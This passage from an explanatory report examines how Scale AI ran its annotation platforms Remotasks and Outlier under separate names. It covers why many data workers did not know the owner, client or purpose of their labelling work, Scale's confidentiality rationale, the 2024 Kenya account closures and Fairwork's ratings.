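# Remotasks and Outlier: why many workers did not know they worked for Scale AI

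## Scale AI, its two worker platforms and what was kept from workers

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells training data to artificial intelligence (AI) developers and the US government. This data consists of images, text and judgements that people have labelled or written so that AI systems can learn from them. Scale set up websites under other names to find the people who make the data, launching Remotasks in 2017 and Outlier in 2023. Many of the workers who signed up did not know that Scale owned the site, and often they did not know which company would receive their work or what it was for.

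### Annotation, and why AI companies buy it from a middleman

The trade calls this work annotation. Machine-learning systems find patterns in very large numbers of examples, which people often have to sort and mark first. To teach a car to recognise a cyclist, workers mark every cyclist, vehicle and pedestrian in a video, frame by frame. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, described a man in Nairobi who needed eight hours to annotate a clip of several seconds and earned about $10 for it. Annotation is still needed after a system works, because systems fail on cases that their training data hardly covered. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the street. Its program could avoid cyclists and pedestrians but could not classify a person walking a bicycle.

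Chatbots created demand for a different kind of annotation, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Workers write examples of the answers that engineers want, and the developer trains a language model on them. Other workers then ask the model questions, compare its responses and choose the better one. With enough of these choices, engineers train a second model to imitate them, and use it to train the chatbot to give answers that people would approve of. People in the industry told Dzieza that a basic preference sold for about $1, and an expert's rating for $50 or more.

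A developer could hire annotators itself, but it needs them in bursts. It may want thousands of people for some months, then a few hundred, then a dozen specialists, then thousands again. A vendor with many clients can move people from one order to the next, at least in principle. (In practice much of the fluctuation lands on the workers, who may have nothing to do for days.)

Companies also use vendors to get more accurate labels. For over a decade, the usual source of cheap annotation was Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where companies posted small jobs for anyone to take, but the results were uneven. When carmakers began investing heavily in self-driving cars in 2017, they wanted labels that were at least 99% accurate. According to MIT Technology Review's *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), they turned to specialised firms that managed both clients and workers more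 closely. One of these was Scale, which let anyone sign up but required applicants to take training courses and pass exams, then monitored their performance. Amazon eventually scheduled Mechanical Turk to close on 30 September 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026).

### Scale, Remotasks and Outlier

Alexandr Wang and Lucy Guo founded Scale in 2016, when Wang was a 19-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By 2022 its clients included Toyota Research, Lyft and OpenAI, and the US Department of Defense had chosen it as one of several suppliers under an agreement worth up to $249 million.

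Scale launched Remotasks in 2017 to build a worldwide pool of inexpensive contractors. It recruited first in the Philippines and Kenya, where wages were low, many people spoke excellent English and outsourcing was already established. In Nairobi, groups of 50 recruits came to an office building every two weeks for a training camp, then went home to work alone. In 2019 Scale expanded into Venezuela, whose economy had collapsed, using referral codes and a social media campaign. It mainly wanted Venezuelans to label lidar scans (three-dimensional images from a car's laser sensors), which was its most laborious work.

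In 2019 the company incorporated a local entity in the Philippines called Smart Ecosystem Philippines Inc., or SEPI, according to business registration documents reported in The Washington Post's *Scale AI’s Remotasks workers in the Philippines cry foul over low pay*. The business therefore had two names there, Remotasks and SEPI, and neither indicated a link to Scale. By 2023 Remotasks claimed on its website to have more than 240,000 "taskers", its word for workers. Wang would not confirm to CNN how many people labelled data for his company.

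In its early years, Remotasks work mostly involved images and driving footage, but by early 2023 the platform also had Americans talking to chatbots all day and rating the replies. In May 2023 Scale began to advertise annotation jobs on its own website for people who knew chemistry, tax or poetry. The separation between Scale and its workforce was therefore never complete, since an American chemist who applied that spring could have seen Scale's name from the start.

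Outlier opened the same year and took on this newer work. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes it as owned and managed by Scale. Its workers write test questions for language models, grade the answers and check facts, and many have degrees or professional experience. Recruiters approached journalists through LinkedIn and Handshake, a job portal for students and graduates. One recent graduate who received such a message had never heard of Outlier, but within a couple of months she was working there close to full time at about $35 an hour. *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026), published by noyb, a digital rights group that has filed complaints against Scale, puts the workforce at more than 900,000 "freelance" workers and lists Meta, OpenAI, Google and the US government among the customers.

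In June 2025, Meta, the parent company of Facebook and already one of Scale's biggest clients, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at $29 billion. Paoli (2025) reported in *Self-made billionaire college dropout Alexandr Wang signs $14.3 billion deal* that Wang left to work on AI at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board, and that Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. The Guardian, in *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, called Scale a "Meta-owned AI firm", though 49% is short of a majority. A worker who has never heard of Scale is also unlikely to know that one of its largest customers now owns nearly half of it.

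Remotasks probably survived into 2026 as the smaller of Scale's two platforms, though the evidence after October 2025 is poor. Okinyi, who worked for Remotasks in Nairobi, recalled in *Impact of Remotasks’ Closure on Kenyan Workers* (2024) that it closed thousands of accounts in African countries in March 2024. The journalist Jon Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, listed Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan as the countries that lost access. In October 2025, AFP (2025) still wrote of Remotasks in the present tense, as a Scale subsidiary that paid around one US cent for tasks that could take hours, while Outlier advertised $30 to $50 an hour for biologists and programmers. AI Gig Jobs, a guide for job seekers, treats Remotasks as open in its *Remotasks Review* (2026) and reports that some of the better work has moved to Outlier, but elsewhere it says Remotasks has "largely migrated" there.

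The two platforms' names are also mixed up in the unofficial trade in worker accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, which calls Remotasks Outlier's sister company, describes a WhatsApp group named "Remotask Accounts" whose organiser offered verified Outlier accounts.

### From the client's order to the worker's screen

A worker on either platform might not know a job's owner (the company behind the website), its client (the company or government body buying the finished data) or its purpose (what the client intends to do with the data). Each piece of information is lost at a different point between the order and the worker's screen. A job that Dzieza took on himself is a convenient example.

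In early 2023 Dzieza signed up for Remotasks and chose a task called GFD Chunking, which turned out to be labelling clothes in social media photos. A job like this begins with a client that has pictures and needs labels. Its engineers agree on the rules with the vendor, then add more as problems appear. For example, if annotators label some shirts but skip the reflections of shirts in mirrors, the model receives contradictory examples, because it can't distinguish a shirt from its reflection. An engineer then adds an instruction to label reflections too. By the time Dzieza reached the paid work, the manual was 43 printed pages long.

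For some jobs, Scale runs the client's data through its own AI systems to get preliminary labels, then posts the results on Remotasks for people to correct. Other data goes straight to the platform, according to company training materials that MIT Technology Review saw. Typically, one group of workers makes a first pass and another checks it.

Once an order is split into small tasks, workers can no longer see its purpose. Someone who draws boxes around jackets can tell that a machine will learn about jackets, but not whether it will help a shop sort its stock, help an advertiser choose its targets or do something else. Dzieza said in an interview for Marketplace's *Teaching AI to think like a human* (2023) that the tasks are often so small that workers cannot work out more than "recognize clothing or something like that". Workers could tell even less from some Remotasks jobs. In one, they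 judged whether snippets of distorted speech came from a robot or a human. In another, they uploaded photographs of themselves staring blankly into a webcam, then grinning, then wearing a motorcycle helmet.

Projects also had code names that stood in for the client's name. The Remotasks training pages included GFD Chunking, Glue Swimsuit and Poster Macadamia, and workers in Kenya had come across Crab Generation and Pillbox Bratwurst. A project called Dolphin brought 1,500 people together in one Slack chat room to train Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot. Nobody could tell the client or the purpose of the work from these names, and in a radio interview that WESA (2023) carried, Dzieza described annotators who knew neither. Scale's competitors do something similar. Appen, an older annotation platform, gives each task a title and an anonymised client number.

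People who signed up on the Remotasks website did not see Scale's name. They entered their computer's specifications, internet speed and contact details, and arrived in a "training center" where each paid task required an unpaid introductory course. In June 2023, Dzieza found that neither company's website mentioned the other. Less than three months later, Scale acknowledged Remotasks as its platform in a short statement, *Scale and Remotasks* (2023), and gave customer confidentiality as the reason for keeping it separate. Remotasks continued to deal with outsiders under its own name. When the labour rights group Equidem sent its findings on data workers to several companies, the reply came from Remotasks, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

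Scale's rival Surge AI also appears to use separate brands. Dzieza traced three generically named sites, Taskup.ai, DataAnnotation.tech and Gethybrid.io, to what appeared to be this one company. Its chief executive would neither confirm nor deny the connection.

Workers on Outlier compete for tasks. Carrer (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, an article for the Italian investigative outlet IrpiMedia, explains that the platform releases tasks in batches that many workers see at once, and that a worker claims a task by clicking on it. When a batch runs out, nobody knows when the next will come, and the wait is unpaid. Workers usually had around twenty minutes for a task and earned half the rate if they ran over. These conditions leave workers little time to work out whom a task is for, though they do not in themselves hide that information.

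Workers might still have figured out who they worked for by sharing what they knew, but rules against discussing the work, even with one another, made that riskier. Most of the workers Dzieza interviewed asked for pseudonyms because they feared losing their accounts. Kenyan taskers did keep unofficial WhatsApp groups, where they told each other about good tasks and taught each other how to do them.

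### Knowing one fact without the others

A worker could know one of these three facts without knowing the others, so evidence that a worker was ignorant of one doesn't show whether they knew the other two. Anyone who marks pedestrians in dashboard video can guess the purpose without knowing which carmaker is paying. One of the Dolphin workers learned that she was training Sparrow, and roughly how, but knew nothing about the company behind Remotasks. A freelance journalist on Outlier told Nieman Lab that she reviewed anonymised conversations from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT, which pointed to the likely clients.

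Telling workers about the owner, the client and the purpose of their work would take different steps. Scale could reveal the owner with one line on a sign-up page. To name a client, it would presumably need the client's consent, since competitors can tell from the data what a developer is building. The purpose is harder to convey, because even a worker who knows the client may see too little of the job to tell what it is for, so somebody would have to explain it.

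Dzieza told Marketplace that annotators generally knew they were working for companies that train AI. They did not know more specific details, such as which system their labels would go into and what that system would do.

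## What workers told reporters

The fullest evidence that workers did not know about Scale comes from interviews, especially those in Dzieza's 2023 feature. He spent six months talking to more than two dozen annotators around the world, some training the newest chatbots and others doing routine labelling. Most did not know that Remotasks belonged to Scale.

### Joe, Victor and Anna

Annotators received repeated warnings not to discuss their work. Dzieza thought these were hardly necessary, because with code names such as Whale Segment and Woodland Gyro and such small tasks, workers knew too little to reveal much.

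He also used Remotasks himself, so his descriptions of signing up, the training courses and the code names are firsthand. He used a VPN, a service that makes a computer appear to be in another country, to see what workers elsewhere saw. When Scale cracked down on people who disguised their location, he lost his account and about $1.50 in earnings.

A 30-year-old in Nairobi, whom Dzieza calls Joe, had earned $1.20 an hour at an outsourcing company called CloudFactory. In 2019 he took a better-paid job running Remotasks training camps, where he taught hundreds of people to annotate. Around the end of 2022 he learned by email that the Kenyan camps were closing, and after that he trained people online. Joe did not know that Scale owned Remotasks until Dzieza told him, so he could not have told the people he had trained before then. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain why he didn't know, since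 he cared enough about the trade to start his own annotation business.

Victor, who joined Remotasks while at university in Nairobi, called himself a "fanatic" about AI. He once stayed up for 36 hours labelling elbows, knees and heads in photographs of crowds, with no idea what the labels were for. In early 2023, someone in one of his WhatsApp groups shared a Time article about workers at another vendor, Sama, who trained ChatGPT to recognise toxic content for less than $2 an hour. The group was angry that such profitable companies paid so badly. The instructions for one of Victor's own tasks were nearly identical to OpenAI's, so he had probably worked on ChatGPT too, for about $3 an hour, though another developer could have borrowed the wording. He too learned about Scale from Dzieza.

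Anna, a Project Dolphin worker in Texas, knew that she was training Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot, but knew "absolutely nothing" about Remotasks. She had applied to a generic listing for online work, which turned out to be for Remotasks, and spent her days talking to the chatbot for about $14 an hour. When she asked it what its purpose was, it gave her a link to DeepMind's website and explained how its developers had trained it. Several other annotators identified their client by asking a chatbot for its company's terms of service. Chatbots can be wrong about which company made them, but Geoffrey Irving, a DeepMind researcher, discussed the pay of Sparrow's annotators with Dzieza, so the project was real and used paid raters.

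One worker found the owner without a reporter's help. While labelling the emotions of people who phoned to order Domino's pizza, this worker did some reading and a web search and discovered that the work was for "a 25-year-old billionaire", a description that fits Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang. The discovery made the worker feel worse about earning "a couple of bucks a week". Workers who looked for the connection could therefore find it, at least if they had a name to start from. Instructions sometimes included the name of a brand or a chatbot, but the brand on a task was not necessarily the client. Domino's might have ordered those labels itself, or a company that makes call-centre software might have.

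### Small businesses on Remotasks

American workers could be just as uninformed, even when the data was their own. Dawn Alderson, who owns a hair salon near Philadelphia, joined Remotasks through an online advertisement in December 2023. A few weeks later, the platform offered her up to $700 per dataset for information about her business, as part of a project code-named Bulba Ice. According to Inc.'s *A Scale AI Subsidiary Targeted Small Businesses for Data* (2024), the business owners who took part did not know who the client was. Alderson sent in sales totals, types of appointment and examples of her stock. Remotasks accepted three of her first five datasets and paid her $2,100, so she compiled 37 more over a weekend.

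Remotasks paid only for datasets that the client accepted, so a company Alderson could not identify decided whether she earned anything for her weekend's work. Participants also worried that the client would turn their figures into a product and sell it back to them, or that the data would reach their competitors. Because nobody knew who the client was, they had no way to check.

Remotasks halted the project in March 2024, after less than two months. People asked on its Slack channel what would happen to their data and their pay. The only manager assigned to them told Inc. about reading these messages for about two weeks under instructions not to reply. The owner of a tutoring company said that most of those who complained lost access to the channel and that at least 50 accounts were deactivated. Alderson lost access too, and three weeks later she received an email rejecting all 37 datasets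 because she had repeated some questions. She says a manager had told her that this was allowed. A Scale spokesperson said that the company had received more submissions than it expected, had contacted every participant and had paid for all eligible data. Several participants disputed this.

At least one of them, Lain Myers-Brown, knew about Scale by the time she spoke to the magazine. She had submitted data for a comic book store, and she complained about the people "employed by Scale" who ran the project. Knowing that Scale was the owner did not help her find out who would use the store's data.

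Mark Graham, an Oxford researcher who studies platform work, told Inc. that workers might care a lot about the purpose of a task. Someone who labels aerial images from a drone, he said, cannot tell whether they are training a toy aeroplane or a military drone.

### Outlier

Outlier's owner seems to have been easier to discover. The journalists who spoke to Nieman Lab in 2025 had not heard of the platform before 2024, but they may well have learned who owned it once they worked there. By then Scale was advertising for journalists under its own name, and its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, answered questions about Outlier's recruiting. In *AI chatbots are the new digital sweatshops*, an issue of his newsletter The Tynan Files, the technology journalist Dan Tynan describes an unexpected email inviting him to apply for a job as an "AI English Writer". It led him to Outlier, a company he had never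 heard of, and some more digging led him to Scale.

Some workers knew about Scale and were confused anyway. In March 2024, an anonymous worker in Medford, Oregon, wrote in a Handshake review that Scale had recruited them for Outlier but the contract was for Remotasks. "Confused yet? Yeah, that's the point, I think," the reviewer wrote, and also accused the platform of suspending accounts on payday to avoid paying. The reviewer was guessing about the motive, and nobody has checked the story. Unlike Joe, who did not know there was another name behind the one he had, the reviewer knew all three names but could not tell which was the employer.

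A developer in Arcata, California, had left a much more positive review three months earlier, praising the flexible hours and the pay. The developer said each project had a Slack channel for talking to co-workers and team leaders. So any ban on discussing the work with colleagues cannot have applied everywhere, at least among people on the same project.

Most workers still did not know who the clients were, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*. Its reporters, Michael Bird and Nathan Schepers, contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50 who worked for Outlier or its competitors. They report that Outlier used code names such as Cabbage Patch, Jellyfish Rubrics and Laurelin Sun for both clients and projects. Workers had to sign nondisclosure agreements, and a language specialist in western Europe said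 that Outlier strictly forbade them to discuss their "suspicions" about who the clients were. The reporters needed an internal document to establish that Google was one.

By 2026, some Outlier workers were unsure what they were doing even when they could see a well-known product on their screens. The Guardian spoke to ten workers in the UK, the US and Australia, including journalists, teachers and librarians, some of whom had done the work for more than a year. They described using ChatGPT and Claude, or data from Meta, and some guessed that they were training a new Meta model called Avocado. But workers could not reliably identify the client from the product they used. OpenAI said that it had stopped working with Scale in June 2025, so anyone who used ChatGPT in a later task was probably working for another client, perhaps a rival that wanted to compare its own model with OpenAI's.

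The workers were also unsure what their work was for. Outlier had advertised for experts to refine advanced AI, but seven of the ten had searched other people's Instagram and Facebook accounts, tagging individuals by name and recording where they were and who their friends were. Some had to label dog faeces or transcribe the soundtracks of pornography. One worker wondered why anybody needed pictures of dead animals. Another was uneasy about the social media tasks and tried to complete them using only photographs of celebrities. Workers had to decide whether a task was acceptable without knowing what it would lead to. A source at Scale told The Guardian that workers did not review private accounts and that the company did not take on projects involving pornography.

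None of these accounts describes an Outlier worker who first heard of Scale from a reporter, as Joe and Victor did. The connection may have become better known, or reporters may have stopped asking about it.

### When Remotasks left Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan

In March 2024 Remotasks cut off its workers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. The previous December, the payment service AirTM had emailed many Kenyan workers that it was investigating money they had earned through Remotasks. Okinyi, who collected interviews with affected workers, writes that they could no longer withdraw their earnings. Some weeks later AirTM froze their accounts, citing claims that they had obtained the funds improperly, and returned the money to Remotasks. One man could not pay his rent and had to move in with a friend.

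Some workers then received an email from Remotasks saying it was "discontinuing operations in your current location" from 8 March. Citizen Digital's *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (2024) quoted the email from screenshots. Wanga's *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations* (2024) noted that the email gave no specific reason. Remotasks promised to pay for completed work through the payment account on each worker's profile, which for AirTM users could be the account AirTM had frozen.

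Many others found out about the shutdowns only when they tried to log in. According to Gold, a company spokesperson told Rest of World that workers had not been told because of an administrative error, and that the shutdowns were part of "enhanced security protocols". Remotasks had also stopped accepting new workers in several other countries, including Thailand, India, Poland and Vietnam.

Rojas reports in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that Scale later gave AFP a different explanation. Scale acknowledged that it had reduced its presence in Kenya, but said it had closed the accounts because labellers broke its internal rules, and that it had paid them for every completed task. Labellers said Remotasks had cut them off without paying what it owed them. The Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with 800 members, was considering legal action.

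These explanations are hard to reconcile. Some Kenyan workers did break the rules. Victor earned double the Kenyan rate by pretending to be in Malaysia, and others bought false identity documents to pass security checks, as Dzieza had found a year earlier. But the email announced the end of the service for a whole location and contained no accusations against its recipients. Scale might have decided that it could no longer tell who was using its Kenyan accounts, which would connect the rule-breaking with the security protocols, but it did not say so in the email.

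In the email, the company told workers when their access ended and that payment was supposed to follow. It gave reporters its reasons for ending access. According to Gold, remote workers often had few reliable ways to reach a supervisor or pursue a complaint, despite hotlines and Slack channels. Workers who knew only the name Remotasks would also not have known they could write to a parent company in San Francisco.

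### What interviews cannot show

Joe's case shows that a person could work for Remotasks for years, and train its recruits, without hearing of Scale, but it does not show how common this was. Dzieza wrote that most of the annotators he spoke with were unaware of the connection between Remotasks and Scale. He does not say whether he counted the nine people, roughly a third of his sources, who worked for sites that appear to belong to Surge AI. Some of them may never have used Remotasks, and so would have had no particular reason to know who owned it.

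The sample is also small. If he had picked 25 Remotasks workers at random and 15 had not heard of Scale, the share of all Remotasks workers who had not heard of it could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. He did not pick people at random, so the uncertainty is even greater.

Later reporters had the same difficulty. Inc. interviewed eight contractors from the two platforms and saw screenshots of a Remotasks Slack channel with 461,000 members and an Outlier channel with 107,000, though many of those members may have been inactive. In October 2026, the research groups DiPLab and Reversing.Works published a report based on interviews with 35 European Outlier workers, out of some 900,000 people on the platform worldwide. According to Carrer, the report covers pay and tracking software, so it adds little on whether workers knew who their clients were.

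The people who talk to reporters are also unlikely to be typical. Workers with a complaint have more reason to come forward, and nondisclosure agreements keep others quiet. Tynan wrote to five people who listed Outlier on their LinkedIn profiles. Two had replied when he published The Tynan Files, and both said their contracts forbade them to discuss the work. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan annotator in Colombia, told Rojas that a former employer had failed to pay her about $900, but she could not name the company because of an agreement she had signed.

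It is unclear whether the interviews make workers look more or less informed than they are. Workers who know their client may be the most careful to keep quiet, which would make workers overall look less informed. But people who know almost nothing may see little point in answering a reporter, which would have the opposite effect.

What workers knew also changed over time, partly because of the reporting. Joe and Victor learned about Scale during their interviews, and after June 2023 anyone could learn about it from the feature. Workers who joined later were more likely to know who the owner was, so Dzieza's finding about Remotasks in early 2023 may not apply to people who signed up for Outlier in 2025 or 2026.

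## What Scale disclosed and the reasons it gave

Scale has given one reason for running Remotasks under a separate name, which is to protect its clients' confidentiality. It gave this reason to Forbes in April 2023 (Cai, 2023, *How Alexandr Wang Turned An Army Of Clickworkers Into A $7.3 Billion*) and to The Verge that June. On 7 September, after The Washington Post had reported on Remotasks workers in the Philippines, Scale published the reason itself, writing that Remotasks "was established as a separate platform to protect customer confidentiality".

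Scale wrote the statement to help journalists "accurately report on Remotasks", and most of it covers pay, flexible hours and ways for workers to complain. Scale did not explain how a separate name protects a client, or say whether it had told workers about its connection to Remotasks. It does not seem to have published any reason for Outlier's name.

### How visible the link was

Scale did not deny its connection to Remotasks when reporters asked about it. In April 2022, MIT Technology Review described Remotasks as Scale's "worker-facing platform". Matt Park, Scale's senior vice president of operations, answered the magazine's questions about training, support and complaints of missing pay. A year later, Alexandr Wang told Forbes that his Remotasks workers were "very, very important" to building powerful AI systems.

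The companies' websites were less open. Cai found in April 2023 that neither Scale's site nor the Remotasks site mentioned the other, and Dzieza found the same in June. Yet from May, Scale was recruiting experts, including some with security clearance, on its own site. With the September statement, Scale's site did mention Remotasks, but only workers who already had a reason to visit that site were likely to see it.

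Outlier's documents from this period gave workers the name of a different company, Smart Ecosystem, Inc. Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), last updated in July 2024, begins "We are Outlier" and defines "we" as Smart Ecosystem and its affiliates, one of which was SEPI, the local company behind Remotasks in the Philippines. The definition does not name Scale. An undated advertisement for an Outlier job paying up to $31 an hour also offered a contract with Smart Ecosystem. A worker who read these documents would have had to look elsewhere to learn who ran Outlier.

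The link is more obvious on the job portal Handshake, where the employer page is titled *Outlier (Scale AI)*, although the description underneath mentions only Outlier. The oldest review on the page is from December 2023, but the title may be more recent. The reviewer in Medford who complained about three company names did not mention a fourth, Smart Ecosystem.

In late 2024, Scale's executives discussed Outlier openly. Fast Company's *How Scale became the go-to company for AI training* quotes Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, and Scale's field chief technology officer. Zhu said that Outlier had paid tens of thousands of freelancers hundreds of millions of dollars in about a year, and she had just announced improvements for workers, including clearer information about pay and faster support. The article still describes freelancers who often did not know whose AI they were training.

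By the following autumn, Scale's name was in the documents that workers had to accept. Scale AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect on 24 September, begins "We are Scale" and lists the Outlier and Remotasks websites among the company's platforms. The footer of Outlier's *Our Mission* page reads "powered by Scale AI", above a 2025 copyright notice for Smart Ecosystems. Websites often use "powered by" for a software supplier, so a worker could easily miss that Scale owns Outlier. The privacy policy is much clearer, but workers may not have read it.

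### What workers have to keep secret

Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, dated 15 May 2023, forbid workers to disclose who the customers are. Workers may not share instructions, screenshots or other project information with outsiders or "other taskers", and may not discuss projects "outside of the approved project communication channels". The exception for approved channels explains how Outlier workers could talk to colleagues on Slack despite the secrecy rules. Discussing projects in an unofficial WhatsApp group, of the kind that Kenyan taskers used, would break the rule.

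Workers are also not allowed to print project materials, email them to themselves or keep records of them outside Outlier's systems. This makes it harder to leak a client's plans, but also harder for workers in a pay dispute to prove what work they did.

Remotasks' *Community Guidelines* introduce confidentiality in almost the same words, asking workers to take it as seriously as the platform does. Under the heading "Transparency", Remotasks promises to explain how it allocates tasks and to warn workers about changes that affect their pay, but it does not promise to tell them who ordered a task or why.

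The current, undated version of Outlier's *Community Guidelines* is stricter than the 2023 text. It uses the word "require" when telling workers to respect confidentiality, while the 2023 text used "asks". It applies to Outlier, Remotasks, a third platform called HFC and anything else that Scale AI or its subsidiaries run. Workers may not pass information from one platform to another or "de-anonymize" data. The rule against de-anonymizing is probably meant to protect people whose details appear in the data, but a worker could take it as a ban on figuring out who the client is.

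Neither version of Outlier's guidelines states how long these duties last, which gives workers a good reason to stay quiet. The penalties are removal from tasks, a disabled account or "other restrictions", which would not worry someone who has already left, but separate nondisclosure agreements may bind former workers for longer. The privacy company DeleteMe reports that Outlier's terms of service require workers to cover Outlier's legal costs if their work leads to claims, which could include claims about breaches of confidentiality.

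The guidelines require workers to keep the client's identity and the project's content confidential. They do not specifically forbid workers from saying that Scale owns Outlier, and the current text names Scale.

Clients may learn quite a lot about workers, who may know a client only by a code name. Under the 2025 privacy policy, Scale can give a customer a worker's name, location, education and work experience to match people with projects. The earlier Outlier policy mentioned sharing personal information with clients to show that the platform had checked a worker's identity.

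### What confidentiality can explain

Confidentiality is a convincing reason for hiding the client's identity. Annotation orders reveal what a developer is working on, and thousands of people may see them. People in the industry told Dzieza that buyers demand strict secrecy for this reason. Buyers are also secretive about their suppliers. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they used. Scale AI's customers evidently cared about confidentiality too. After Meta bought its stake in Scale, the company publicly assured its other customers that it would keep their data separate and that Wang, who remained a director, would still have to protect their confidential information.

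It is a weaker reason for hiding the purpose. A detailed description of a project could reveal a client's plans, or even its name if only one company makes that kind of product. But Scale could often have given workers a rough idea. If it had told Victor, for example, that the elbows and knees he labelled were for a fitness app or security cameras, competitors would not have learned much.

Secret government work probably affected few Remotasks workers. Cai writes that the US government is unlikely to share classified data with foreign labellers. In 2022 Scale opened an office in St. Louis and planned to hire 200 people, many of them to label data. Workers abroad could still have labelled unclassified images for a military client without knowing it.

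Client confidentiality explains why Scale hid its own name only if knowing the vendor helps a worker identify the client. It might help a little, since a Remotasks worker rating chatbot answers in early 2023 who found out about Scale could have looked up its customers and seen OpenAI. But OpenAI was an obvious guess for anyone rating a chatbot that year. Knowing the vendor would not have narrowed the list of possible clients much either, because OpenAI and Cohere, another AI developer, both also bought data from Surge AI.

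The clients that cared most about secrecy probably would not have been on a public list. In a 2019 pitch deck that Cai saw, Scale told investors it was earning more than $10 million from Apple's self-driving unit, which was known for its secrecy. A worker who searched for Scale's customers at the time might have found Toyota or Lyft but probably not Apple. Someone who knows a vendor's name can mostly find only the clients already publicly linked to it.

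Scale's argument works better for leaks to outsiders. If a worker posts a screenshot from Remotasks, a competitor who does not know that Scale owns the platform cannot match it to Scale's client list. The competitor would also find it harder to find and question Scale's workers. The separate name could have helped in this way in 2017, but it was much less useful after April 2022, when MIT Technology Review reported the connection. A rival company was far more likely to see that article than a new recruit in Nairobi was, so from then on the name probably hid Scale from its own workers better than from its competitors.

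Scale later named itself in the workers' privacy policy but still forbade workers to identify clients, so it apparently no longer needed to hide its own name to protect its clients' identities. Its defenders could reply that by 2025 the connection was too well known to be worth hiding.

### Surge AI and Appen

Surge AI's chief executive, Edwin Chen, gave Dzieza the same reason for the secrecy as Scale, that clients demanded confidentiality. Surge's customers included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, and Chen said the company had 100,000 workers. One person Dzieza interviewed was working on Mechanical Turk when he was invited to Taskup.ai, a site he had never heard of that appeared to be one of Surge's brands. The site had only a navy background and a line of text about getting paid for tasks.

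Surge's example suggests an industry practice, but it does not confirm Scale's reason, because the two companies could have shared other motives. Chen called Surge's way of finding workers "proprietary", which suggests he was protecting his own methods as well as his clients.

Appen kept its clients secret without hiding its own name. In 2022, its workers knew that they worked for Appen but saw only a number for each client. The clients included Google and Facebook, and Appen threatened workers with penalties to keep the clients' names secret. Oskarina Fuentes, the annotator in Colombia, let MIT Technology Review watch her work. Appen's spokesperson then told the magazine that the company could punish Fuentes if the article named a client, so the magazine left the name out.

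### What early employees said

Early Scale employees gave Cai a different reason for the separate brand, saying it made the company's strategy less obvious to competitors and shielded it from scrutiny. Cai does not name them or say how many there were or whether any of them took part in the decision, so they may have been guessing. Scale's account is on the record, but the company has an interest in how people see the decision.

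The company's finances make the point about competitors plausible. According to Cai, Scale's gross margin (the share of revenue left after paying for the work itself) fell from about 65% in early 2018 to nearly 30% by the last quarter, because Scale was paying outside agencies to find labellers. It then expanded Remotasks, and by mid-2019 the margin was 69%. Having its own cheap workforce had become one of Scale's main advantages, and other companies could copy it. Kevin Guo, whose company Hive had once run a similar platform, told Cai that "anyone who puts up a team can compete with you".

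Scale may also have wanted to protect its image as a technology company. Manu Sharma, co-founder of the rival company Labelbox, complained that Scale marketed itself that way when it was no different from an outsourcing firm. More customers might have agreed with him if Scale's website had advertised the 240,000 people on Remotasks.

The point about scrutiny fits the later years better than the beginning. Scale created Remotasks in 2017, and its revenue was still below $3 million in August 2018, so few reporters were likely asking about its labellers' pay when it chose the name. By 2022 and 2023, reporters were asking about pay, and Scale had more reason to keep the brands apart. Even then, its executives answered questions about Remotasks, which one would not expect from a company determined to hide it.

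Scale could have had all of these motives. A separate name may have reassured clients in 2017 and later been convenient in other ways. But the employees' account needs fewer assumptions than Scale's to explain why Scale hid its ownership.

### Client files on public Google Docs

In June 2025 it emerged that Scale had left private emails and confidential training materials for Meta, Google and xAI in public Google Docs. Outsiders could open the files and edit some of them. *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document* (Ticong, 2025) describes the findings of Business Insider, which reviewed dozens of the documents.

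*Scale AI's Use of Public Google Docs Exposes Client and Contractor Data* (2025), an item in the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that thousands of files were exposed and that some contained contractors' personal data. Scale said it was conducting a "thorough investigation" and had disabled public sharing from its systems.

Scale probably used public documents because a link that anyone can open is an easy way to reach thousands of contractors who join and leave all the time. The developer in Arcata who reviewed Outlier on Handshake mentioned a Google Doc with instructions for each project. Some workers may have learned their client's name from such documents, while others on the same platform saw only a code name.

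Scale forbade workers to print instructions, yet it left client files open on the internet. Hiding its name from those workers did nothing to prevent this, so the separate brand was not much of a safeguard. The exposed files do not prove that confidentiality was a pretext, since companies often fail to protect things they care about.

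## What audits and legal cases add

Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, has rated Remotasks three times and never given it more than two points out of ten. Its researchers ask platforms for documents, read their contracts and survey their workers, then score every platform against the same rules. None of those rules requires a platform to tell workers who owns it.

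### How Fairwork scores a platform

Fairwork has five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second only if it has earned the first. The researchers award a point only when they have clear evidence, so a missing point means they could not confirm that the platform meets the standard, though it may.

Fairwork's worker surveys are small. For its first two ratings of Remotasks, it surveyed up to 60 workers on each global platform, and for the third up to 70. All of them had used the platform for at least a month. Fairwork uses their answers to check whether platforms follow their own policies, and says the samples are not meant to be representative.

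Fairwork's *Work in the Planetary Labour Market* (2021), its first ratings of online platforms, did not include Remotasks. Remotasks received two points in Fairwork (2022), one in Fairwork (2023) and two in Fairwork (2025), so a score quoted without its year can mislead.

| Year | Remotasks' score | What it earned points for | Workers surveyed on all platforms |
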